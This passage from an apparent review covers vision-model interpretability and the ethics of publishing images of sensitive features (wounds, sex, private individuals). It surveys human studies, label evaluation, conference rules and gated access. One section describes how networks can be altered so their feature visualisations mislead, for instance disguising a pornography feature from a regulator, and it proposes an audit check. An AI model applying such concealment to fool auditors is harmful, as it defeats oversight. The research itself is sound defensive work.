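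In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs as references and 82 per cent of the time with feature visualisations. Without references, their accuracy was about forty points lower than with photographs, little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. A single strongly activating photograph gave 73 per cent accuracy, about the same as a full set of 18 feature visualisations (72 per cent). The full set of photographs gave 91 per cent. An author who has one publishable photograph, perhaps of an actor who agreed to its use, may therefore help readers at least as much by printing it as by printing a full set of visualisations.

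Three participants stressed how much the weakly activating pictures had helped them. For a sensitive feature, those pictures would usually be harmless, like the landscapes Goh got by lowering the score of Yahoo's filter. Authors could print them even if they withheld everything else.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two images people chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability is mainly about how networks handle natural images, which is reasonable for a model like CLIP. A more serious weakness is that people could choose correctly while misunderstanding what a feature detects. For example, someone who mistakes a detector of red smears for a detector of wounds could still usually pick the right photograph.

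### Finding the part of a photograph that matters

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that makes this kind of mistake easier to detect. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the neuron's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more strongly.

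The researchers recruited 50 people online for each kind of reference. Participants who saw no references were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because they could often guess that covering the main object would matter. Every kind of reference picture raised this to only 66 or 67 per cent. Feature visualisations had no clear advantage over photographs here, although they are supposed to isolate what causes an activation.

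| Task | Feature visualisations (% correct) | Photographs (% correct) | No references (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the activating photograph, 18 references, first experiment | 82 | 92 | Close to 50 |
| The same, second experiment | 72 | 91 | – |
| The same, one reference | 64 | 73 | – |
| Pick the better of two partly covered copies, nine references | 67 | 66 to 67 | 60 |

One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the neuron, and did about as well as the others. This supports covering injured people's faces instead of their wounds, but this approach would not help with a feature that responds to faces or naked bodies.

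### Harder tests and newer models

A much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used the task of picking the activating photograph with 767 neurons from nine models and more than 1,900 online participants. Photographs helped participants more than feature visualisations did for every model on which the researchers compared the two.

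A slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the models, used candidates from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the most extreme photographs. Accuracy with feature visualisations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Readers therefore learn little about a feature's weaker activations even from a complete set of top dataset examples. Claims about weaker activations need charts like Goh and colleagues' instead, so readers assessing those claims lose less than they might expect when the top nine pictures are withheld.

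Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's activation range, which carry almost no information about the neuron. Participants should have had to guess, but they still scored 60.0 per cent on one model and 53.6 per cent on another, because they could rule out the candidate that resembled the weakly activating references.

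Some of the accuracy in the earlier studies probably came from this shortcut. But it can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because participants in Borowski and colleagues' study also did better with a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of six vision transformers into features. The 377 participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. Clicking scores, where 50 is chance, were 86 for a model trained conventionally on labelled images, 79.7 for CLIP and 71 for DINOv2. Participants all saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

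Across the six models, people understood features better when the activity was concentrated in a small part of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top-activating images may fail to explain features whose activity is spread out. A feature for blood is probably active in a small area, while one for violence may depend on a whole scene. If so, readers would need more than the usual nine pictures to judge the label "violence".

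### The most useful pictures show real people

In these comparisons, dataset examples are the best evidence of what kind of photograph activates a feature. For a sensitive feature, they are also the images most likely to show an actual victim or someone who never agreed to appear. Feature visualisations are usually safer for the people depicted, but readers learn less from them.

This conflict is less severe than it looks because useful photographs don't have to come from the open web. Authors can search a screened collection, or one whose subjects have consented, for images that strongly activate the feature. They should report how those activations compare with the highest ones on the web images, so readers know whether the substitutes are typical.

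Realistic pictures from a diffusion model, like those Zhou and colleagues' raters preferred, might also help readers if the model adds no misleading details. Repeating Borowski and colleagues' task with generated pictures, ordinary photographs and older visualisations would show how much of the advantage of photographs remains when the pictures don't show real people.

### How feature visualisations can mislead

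Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that publishing only feature visualisations is a risky way to avoid the problem. They altered networks so that the visualisations had nothing to do with what the neurons normally detect.

For example, suppose one neuron responds to feathers with activation f, and another to doughnuts with activation d. The researchers added a small classifier whose output e is 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image made by optimisation. They then built a new neuron that, in simplified form, has the activation

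max(0, d − k · e) + max(0, f − k · (1 − e))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, e is 1, so the first term disappears and the neuron responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, e is 0, so the second term disappears and the picture that emerges shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues used a method that could give each neuron in a network's last layer another neuron's picture. With a small change to the method, they could make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, a method that did not use a classifier gave all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical pictures without changing the accuracy.

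A company could in principle use such a trick to make a pornography feature look like a flower detector to a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be realistic, but the possibility means that a catalogue of innocent feature visualisations does not prove that a model has no sensitive features. They also cite work that manipulates dataset examples. An auditor with access to the model could measure a feature's response to their own labelled photographs, which is harder to fake.

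The researchers also examined an unmodified network. They compared the activity caused by photographs of a class, such as cats, with the activity caused by the feature visualisation for that class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the two patterns of activity were about as dissimilar as those caused by photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more alike only in later layers. A feature visualisation can therefore activate the right neuron at the end of the network even though earlier layers process it differently from photographs of the class.

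Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images excite a neuron most and least does not guarantee that anyone can predict its response to other images. A guarantee is a high standard, though, and participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment answered correctly 82 per cent of the time without one. Geirhos and colleagues' more moderate practical advice is to use feature visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and to combine them with other evidence, including dataset examples. For sensitive features, dataset examples are the photographs that authors have most reason to withhold.

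### Can a label replace the picture?

A label would be a good substitute for pictures if people could predict a feature's behaviour equally well from either. None of these experiments compared a group given only a label with a group given only pictures, so the best evidence comes from tests of the labels themselves.

Chiaburu and colleagues had a program divide each image into 16 squares and describe each square in words. Gemma, a language model, used the descriptions and the feature's activation in each square to generate a label for the feature. It then used the label and descriptions of new images to predict the feature's activations in those images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect.

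For two features, the researchers gave a similar task to 16 people. Gemma scored 0.66 on "branches" and 0.88 on "water", while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Words can evidently convey a lot about things with everyday names. But Gemma's average score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations of autoencoder, model and dataset. Many of its labels were generic, and the descriptions left out visual detail that a better label might have needed. A low score can therefore mean either that the feature is hard to interpret or that the describing program did poorly.

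The people who wrote more detailed descriptions were also better at recognising images in which the feature was completely inactive. This result comes from a few images, but it suggests that the description "red streaks on bare skin, with or without an injury" would help readers more than "injury".

A label that is too broad can seem correct when someone checks it only against a feature's top images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. Given six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), it responds to the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits all three of those images, so it gets the same perfect score as "pet". The mistake becomes visible only when someone checks the other three images. Similarly, the label "violence" could fit every top image of a feature that responds only to blood.

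The opposite test checks whether everything that fits the label activates the neuron, and it favours labels that are too narrow. "Dog" gets a perfect score because both dogs activate the neuron, although the cat does too. A better measure divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. This gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Authors who withhold a picture should report a score of this kind, because a list of top images that fit the label doesn't show whether everything that fits the label activates the neuron.

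Machine-written labels do badly when people check them across the whole range of activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested five labelling methods on 200 randomly chosen neurons from two vision models. Online workers marked which images matched each label, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with the neurons' activations. The average correlation ranged from 0.12 for the worst method to 0.19 for the best.

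Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods use only the strongest activations and produce labels that are too specific. Some labels may still be useful despite the low scores. The workers made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images in a trial, and many neurons respond to several subjects that a single label can't cover. Sparse autoencoder features might be easier to label.

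A program can also test labels on images generated from them, as Ferrando and colleagues did. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares all the labels in a list this way. The score for a label is

(a − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where a is the average response to that label's images, and "lowest" and "highest" are the lowest and highest averages for any label in the list. The best label in the list therefore always scores 1, even if it is wrong. For the invented feature 2071, "bleeding wound" might score 1 simply because nobody had included "beetroot juice" or "red paint". Authors who use this test for a sensitive feature should publish the list and include innocent explanations in it.

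Human descriptions also need checking. Colin and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their descriptions of features. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68 on a five-point scale, but this was also the model for which different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed least. The descriptions of DINOv2's features also matched the images less well than those for any other model except SigLIP. An author's certainty that a hidden picture shows a wound is therefore weak evidence that it does.

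Numbers can support some claims about features without labels or images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2's features with WordNet, a database that groups things into broader and narrower categories. In one layer, they found 90 features that each responded to all the ImageNet classes in a broader category, such as warships or woodwind instruments, and to no others. Readers can understand this finding without seeing any images. A similar test of sensitive features would need a lawful collection of images already sorted into suitable categories, and ImageNet mostly lacks such categories.

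### An invented case of 400 missing features

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that researchers study 10,000 features and decide that 400 are sensitive. If 76 per cent of the other 9,600 features (7,296) and only 50 per cent of the sensitive ones (200) are interpretable, the true overall rate is 7,496 in 10,000, or about 75 per cent.

If the researchers leave out the 400, the rate they report is 76 per cent. In general, the omission changes the result by

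s · (p − q)

where s is the sensitive share of all features, p is the rate for the other features and q is the rate for the sensitive ones. Here that is 0.04 × (0.76 − 0.50), or about one percentage point. Few readers would care about such a small error in the headline figure.

Omitting the images affects claims about the sensitive features themselves far more. Readers can't find out that these features are much harder to interpret than the rest, and if they aren't told about the omission, they may assume that the 76 per cent rate applies to everything the model learned. They also can't check whether the features labelled "nudity" respond mainly to women, or whether those labelled "violence" respond to anything more than blood.

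If a paper declares how many features it omitted, readers can still estimate the overall rate of interpretable features. With 400 features missing, the true rate is at least 73 per cent, if none of the 400 is interpretable, and at most 77 per cent, if all of them are. Readers still can't estimate the rate among the sensitive features, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

The researchers could restore some of the missing information by reporting how many of the 400 features are sexual, violent, hateful or tied to identifiable people, and how many in each group they found interpretable. They should count dead features separately, which Goodfire did not do. Readers could then see the gap between 50 and 76 per cent, but they would have to trust the researchers' judgement of what each feature meant.

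Independent viewers could check that judgement on a random sample. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides a precedent. Its researchers mixed randomly chosen neurons and autoencoder features, then rated how interpretable each was without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same, and both groups found the autoencoder features more interpretable than the neurons. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people in their task, so outside viewers may not need to be specialists.

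In the invented case, 50 features drawn at random from the 400 would be enough for a useful check. If viewers found 25 of them interpretable, the 95 per cent confidence interval for all 400 would run from about 37 to 63 per cent, which is below 76. Someone other than the researchers should draw the sample, so that the researchers can't choose the features easiest to defend. The viewers should see harmless features mixed in with the sensitive ones and write their own descriptions before reading the researchers' labels.

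The sample also limits how many times people view sensitive images. With nine dataset examples per feature and three viewers for each, 50 features would mean 1,350 viewings. Testing all 400 features with Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's method would cost only about 1,400 dollars at the rate they estimated for a whole network. But with 30 people per feature, each looking at ten strongly activating pictures, it would involve 120,000 viewings.

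Viewers should also check some of the other 9,600 features, because the classifier or person who picked out the 400 will have made mistakes. If a random sample of 300 contained no sensitive features, the researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the 9,600, or 96 features, were sensitive. Because that many could still have been missed, the researchers should not describe the published set as free of sensitive material.

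A random sample of features will probably not include any particular one, so it can't settle a dispute about that feature. If a paper makes a claim about feature 2071 specifically, independent viewers should examine that feature's pictures whether or not it was in the sample. The researchers could ask them to choose between "bleeding wound" and other labels, such as "red smears on skin", and report how many chose each.

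## Proposed rules for publishing disturbing findings

Authors who find a sensitive feature have few written rules for deciding whether and how to publish its images. The most detailed proposal covers quoting harmful text, and the major AI conferences regulate how researchers collect data much more closely than what they publish.

### Advice written for harmful text

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) gives guidelines for language researchers whose papers quote hate speech, misinformation or stereotypes. The guidelines are meant to protect the people represented in the data, the people who work with it, and the people who read or review the paper. They also distinguish harmful content that researchers look for from harmful content they find by chance while studying something else, which is more likely to catch them unprepared.

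For the research itself, they recommend telling the team about the risks beforehand, checking in regularly, limiting how much each person sees, offering psychological support and debriefing everyone at the end. Before publication, they advise authors to warn their employer's press and legal departments and consider removing their private contact details from the web. Researchers had received abuse after publishing two papers on gender bias and online misogyny. A team that studies sensitive features could adopt all of this advice unchanged.

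Kirk and colleagues think the safest choice is to print no harmful examples in a paper, but they accept that some arguments need them. They say authors who include examples should "preview", "distance", "disclaim" and "respect". Authors can document these steps on a form called HarmCheck, which has a heading for each step and another for protection during the research.

| HarmCheck heading | What authors report | Does it suit images the researchers made? |
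|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Who was at risk and how the team protected them | Yes, but it has no question about whether to make the image |
| Preview | Warnings, at least a page before the first example | Yes |
| Distance | How the paper separates the examples from the authors' own views | Partly, because the authors made the image |
| Disclaim (optional) | Where the material came from, and corrections of false claims | Yes, as an account of how they made the image |
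| Respect | How the authors limited slurs and hid identities | Yes, unless the person's likeness is the finding |

The one-page gap matters more for pictures than for text, because readers take in a picture at a glance. Kirk and colleagues also advise keeping harmful examples off the first page, where many vision papers put their most striking figure. They acknowledge that warnings might reinforce harm but expect the benefits to outweigh that risk. The experiments on warnings suggest that the main benefit is letting readers choose whether to look.

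Researchers will find it harder to distance themselves from a feature visualisation than from a hateful post that someone else wrote, because they generated the picture and chose the feature, the regulariser and often the best of several attempts. They can still say that they don't endorse the picture, but it would be more informative to say how many they made and how they picked this one. Kirk and colleagues also suggest printing a watermark across a harmful example. This would suit pictures well, because a watermark such as "synthetic image, feature 2071" is less likely than a caption to be separated from the picture. It should not cover the part that readers need to check.

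Some of the advice is harder to apply to images than to text. Readers can still follow a sentence when placeholders replace a slur and the name of its target, but covering the central part of a picture leaves them much less to interpret. The same problem arises in one of Kirk and colleagues' examples, a paper on hateful emoji. An asterisk can replace a vowel in a swear word, but an asterisk over an emoji would hide all of it. Another of their examples, a study of online rumours, avoided some quotation by using an abstract example of a conversation. Similarly, a vision paper could explain its method with a harmless feature and use sensitive pictures only for claims that depend on them.

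Kirk and colleagues apply HarmCheck to images once, in a favourable assessment of Birhane and colleagues' audit of LAION-400M. Abeba Birhane worked on both papers, so the assessment is not an independent test. The audit's screenshots included the search website's interface, which showed readers where the images came from. Blurring hid the people's identities and broke the visual link between them and the offensive text. This worked because much of the audit's evidence was in the text. Blurring would work less well for images of a model's features, because the evidence for a feature's label is usually in the picture.

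HarmCheck also has two gaps. It is meant for researchers who deliberately study harmful content, so it would not have covered the first sexual images that Kazemi and colleagues got from CLIP by accident. It also has no question about what readers lose when harmful examples are omitted. Researchers who left out every violent feature without saying so could truthfully report that they had kept harmful examples to a minimum. Kirk and colleagues warn elsewhere that crude filtering can erase the experiences of whole communities, so adding a line for the number of omitted examples would fit their reasoning.

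### What NeurIPS, CVPR and ACL require

NeurIPS and CVPR are leading conferences for research on vision models, but neither NeurIPS's Code of Ethics nor CVPR's 2026 author guidelines mentions offensive figures or warnings for readers. In 2022, CVPR reserved the right to reject papers for "clearly offensive content", though only in rare situations. Its 2026 guidelines refer instead to "grave ethical issues", so authors have to guess whether an explicit figure would count.

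NeurIPS is stricter about talks than about papers. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) advises speakers to avoid examples and imagery "of a sexual, racial, or otherwise offensive nature" and to use only material they are completely confident is appropriate. This makes some sense, because an audience can't skip a slide the way readers can skip a page.

ACL comes closest to a rule on warnings, but only for study participants. In its checklist for authors, ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for ACL's conferences, gives the example of an experiment that might show offensive content and adds, "Ideally, the participants should be warned." Someone paid to rate pictures of injuries should get a warning, but a reader who sees the same pictures in the paper may not. The checklist also includes a question about how authors checked their data for offensive content and identifying information. ACL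 Rolling Review accepts that offensive content may be part of the research question.

NeurIPS expects anyone who creates a dataset "with real data of real people" to ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". CVPR's 2025 and 2026 guidelines let authors simply state that an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, has approved their use of personal data. Authors without this approval should discuss whether and how they obtained consent.

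For existing datasets, CVPR encourages authors to check for consent but does not require them to. Most dataset examples come from existing collections, so authors can print a stranger's photograph without finding out whether that person consented. CVPR does suggest a good question: "Could the use of the data be degrading or embarrassing for some people?" A photograph printed as an example of what activates a pornography feature could easily be both degrading and embarrassing for the person in it.

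CVPR also advises authors to replace a harmful application if it is incidental to their paper's contribution, for example by classifying birds instead of ethnic groups. This advice was written for applications, but it would work well for figures. It would have favoured Ghiasi and colleagues' music feature over their morbid one. It doesn't help when the paper is about the sensitive feature itself.

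CVPR also bans links that add content to a submission, so authors can't put a disturbing figure on a click-through web page or in a gated archive for reviewers. They can put it in the supplementary file, which reviewers don't have to read. This spares reviewers who would rather not look, but the reviewers might then accept a paper without anyone having checked its most disputed pictures.

Reviewers at all three can refer a paper for ethics review. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it, and the program chairs reject papers on ethical grounds only in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label flagged papers publicly, and lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper. These rules protect authors from unfair suspicion, but researchers with a similar problem may never see the ethics reviewers'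 advice.

At ACL, a paper with a disturbing figure might not get a full ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, tell reviewers that a dataset on a sensitive topic does not automatically need one. It may need one if annotators see traumatising material, or if the work involves particular marginalised communities. About 4 per cent of past submissions received a full review, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*.

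The conferences also treat the law differently. NeurIPS tells authors to ensure they comply with it and prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tells ethics reviewers to judge papers by ACL's code and not to rely on national laws, since authors may live in other countries. This is sensible for minimum wages, one of its examples, but works less well for images that are illegal to hold in some countries, because a reviewer there might commit an offence by downloading the paper.

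Much therefore depends on how carefully authors explain their decisions, and many do it badly. ACL began publishing authors' completed checklists with its EMNLP 2025 conference (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They judged 44.9 per cent of the justifications for answering "No" to be poor, often because they were very short or blank. They also found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work and 6 per cent of checklists contained contradictions.

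Some of those authors may have been right that their work carried little risk, and a short justification can be good. But a new checklist question about disturbing figures would probably get many empty answers. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would prevent blank answers but not evasive ones. A question that asks for a number, such as how many features the authors left out, would be harder to evade.

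### The ban on the Lenna photograph

One publisher, the IEEE, has gone further and banned a particular image from its computer journals. *Playboy image from 1972 gets ban from IEEE computer journals* (2024) recounts that researchers had used a photograph of a model from a 1972 issue of *Playboy* to test image processing since 1973. The usual version, known as "Lenna" or "Lena", shows only her face and bare shoulder. Critics' main objection was that the field's attachment to the image made some women feel unwelcome, rather than that it was explicit.

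In March 2024, the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association and publisher, told its members by email that it would ban the "Lena" photograph from new submissions starting 1 April. 404 Media's *Scientific Journal Bans Images of ‘Lena,’ Researchers’ Favorite Centerfold* quotes the email. IEEE explains on its page for authors, *Improve Your Graphics*, that it is acting partly "with respect to the wishes of the subject of the image".

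SPIE, which publishes research on optics, had adopted a milder rule in 2019. It first encouraged authors to replace the photograph, and six months later stopped considering new submissions that used it "without convincing scientific justification".

Both rules hinder research very little, because many other photographs can test an image-processing method equally well. The photographs that most strongly activate a feature are harder to replace, so SPIE's rule is the better guide for publishing them, because it requires authors to explain what the picture shows that another could not. If a vision model trained on old engineering papers had a feature for the Lenna photograph itself, SPIE would let the authors argue for printing it, while IEEE's wording makes no exception for research about the image. A description would probably be enough in this case, since most readers in the field know the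 photograph.

An outright ban is also easier to enforce for one famous photograph than for feature visualisations. Editors can't list pictures that nobody has made yet, and if they banned all "offensive" pictures, they would have to decide case by case which ones counted.

IEEE's reason for the ban applies to more images than the ban covers. IEEE took the woman's wishes into account even though she had posed for a magazine and her photograph had circulated for half a century. People whose photographs ended up in a web-scale dataset, usually without being asked, have at least as strong a claim to have their wishes considered.

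### Dangerous ideas and offensive pictures

Some findings may be dangerous to spread even if the paper contains nothing offensive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. His 2011 typology distinguishes between hazards that come from an idea itself and hazards that come from how someone presents it, which can provoke harmful states of mind. A method for generating nude pictures of real people belongs mainly in the first group, and a gory photograph in the second.

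When interpretability researchers argue about whether to publish, it is mostly over a different danger, which is that a better understanding of neural networks might help companies build more powerful AI faster than it helps anyone make AI safe. Some who worry about this suggest showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first, since publication can't be undone, and publishing routine findings freely. Others reply that openness attracts newcomers and exposes mistakes, that interpretability has contributed little to making AI more powerful, and that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing.

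The claim that interpretability has contributed little has become harder to defend. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits studies of attention, the mechanism by which a network relates parts of its input to each other, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Many of those studies may have been informal analyses rather than the structured work most interpretability researchers publish.

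Revealing that a model has a sensitive feature, such as CLIP's feature for wounds, rarely helps anyone build a stronger model. The more realistic danger is that someone will use such a feature to make abusive images.

Writing a finding as a plain sentence can help separate the danger of the information from the offensiveness of the picture. "Feature 900 of this public generator controls nudity" would offend almost nobody, but it could help someone who wants to make nude images. Conversely, a picture that compares people to animals can offend even when the written finding poses little danger, as OpenAI's one-sentence report on neuron 1257 showed. When a model links a private person to pornography, even the sentence does harm if it includes the person's name.

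Authors should choose protections that suit the harm. Warnings, covers and blurring can reduce offence, but to limit misuse, authors have to withhold or delay releasing material that makes it easier, such as code, weights or a feature's index number.

### Gated access and the objections to it

Gated access can in principle help with both harms. Outsiders can check the evidence without the authors making it public, and whoever grants access can require applicants to protect the people depicted. NeurIPS suggests a similar arrangement for models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct first. CVPR also lists gated release of models as one way to reduce harm.

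A gate protects pictures better than ideas. If each of 100 approved applicants has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the material, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰

or about 63 per cent. If the secret is a feature's number, one leak may be enough to make the gate useless. A leaked photograph also harms the person in it, but probably reaches fewer people than if it had appeared in the paper.

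The strongest scientific objection to gates is that they make independent checking harder. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. If both groups had kept their evidence behind gates, the third group would have needed permission from each, and either could have turned away anyone who seemed likely to find a mistake. In its code, NeurIPS asks authors to make research materials accessible for outside scrutiny.

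Access is also likely to be unequal, because the people who grant it will tend to trust applicants from well-known universities and companies. OpenReview, the website that handles submissions to NeurIPS, already has a similar disparity, since new profiles without an institutional email address can wait up to two weeks for approval. Students, journalists and independent researchers may find it hard to prove that they deserve access to pornographic or violent material. Members of a group that a feature demeans may have the same difficulty, although Kirk and colleagues argue that those members' experience should guide decisions about what is harmful.

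The model's owner may also benefit from secrecy. A company that finds a racist feature in its own product can say it is withholding the pictures out of respect, and choose who sees them. It may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell. Goodfire's offer to share its unmoderated features with safety researchers shows another weakness, since applicants had to ask the company that had removed those features.

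A university archive or another body with no stake in the model would be a better gatekeeper. It could publish its criteria and report how many people applied, how many it refused and why. The conference rules don't specify who should pay for this.

### How the rules would apply to one invented paper

Suppose researchers write a paper about three features from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP. Feature 2071 is the "bleeding wound" feature from the earlier example. Feature 3310 responds to sexual photographs of adults. Feature 5127 responds to one particular woman, who runs a village bakery and has never been famous. The researchers have nine dataset examples for each feature, all legal to possess where they work. They also have optimised images for the first two features.

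| Source of advice | Feature 2071 (wounds) | Feature 3310 (sex) | Feature 5127 (the baker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warn a page ahead, print few examples, hide identities | The same | Remove or blur anything that identifies her |
| NeurIPS | Keep the pictures off slides | Keep the pictures off slides | Minimise exposure unless she consents |
| CVPR | Consider whether the photographs degrade anyone | The same | Discuss consent or state a board's approval |
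| ACL Rolling Review | Explain any checks for offensive content | The same | Explain how the authors made her anonymous, or why they couldn't |
| IEEE's reason for its ban | Respect the wishes of the people shown | The same | Respect her wishes |

The advice is most consistent about the baker. None of it supports printing her face or name without a good reason, and most of it favours asking her first. Covering her face would prevent readers from checking that the nine photographs show the same woman, but someone outside the team could confirm this from the originals.

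For the wound feature, printing only a few examples, as Kirk and colleagues advise, makes the label harder to check. Researchers who print only three of the nine photographs will probably choose three obvious wounds and leave out the photograph of the cook with beetroot juice on both hands, which is the best reason to doubt the label. They could follow the advice and still be fair by always including the example that fits the label worst.

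Images of the sexual feature could appear in the paper but not in a talk at NeurIPS. NeurIPS also tells speakers to describe everything important aloud for people who can't see the slides, so a speaker who follows that advice will already have a verbal description to use instead. CVPR's link ban would cause more trouble, because the paper couldn't link to a gated archive of the photographs for reviewers.

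The most serious conflict is between two instructions in NeurIPS's own code: to protect privacy and to provide enough information for others to reproduce the results. If the weights are public, anyone who knows that the baker's feature is number 5127 can try to make a picture of her. They could also optimise an image to excite features 5127 and 3310 together, much as Goh combined a pornography filter with a classifier of places. The authors have a good reason to publish the wound feature's number and withhold the baker's. However, someone with photographs of her could find her feature without the published number by running them through the model, and the people most likely to want to humiliate her may well have them.

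The rules don't settle whether the authors may make an optimised picture of the baker at all. NeurIPS's consent rule covers "real data of real people", and it is unclear whether that includes a new picture made from a model's weights. CVPR comes closer by asking authors to consider what they could deduce about people without their consent. None of these rules clearly requires the authors to tell readers that they left out her pictures, or to tell the baker that a public model can recognise her.

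The researchers could avoid part of the problem by following CVPR's advice to replace a harmful example. One of them, or a volunteer, could look for a feature that responds to their own photographs and agree to its publication. If they found one, they could show, without exposing the baker, that CLIP has features for people who are not famous. They would still need someone outside the team to check any claim about feature 5127 itself.
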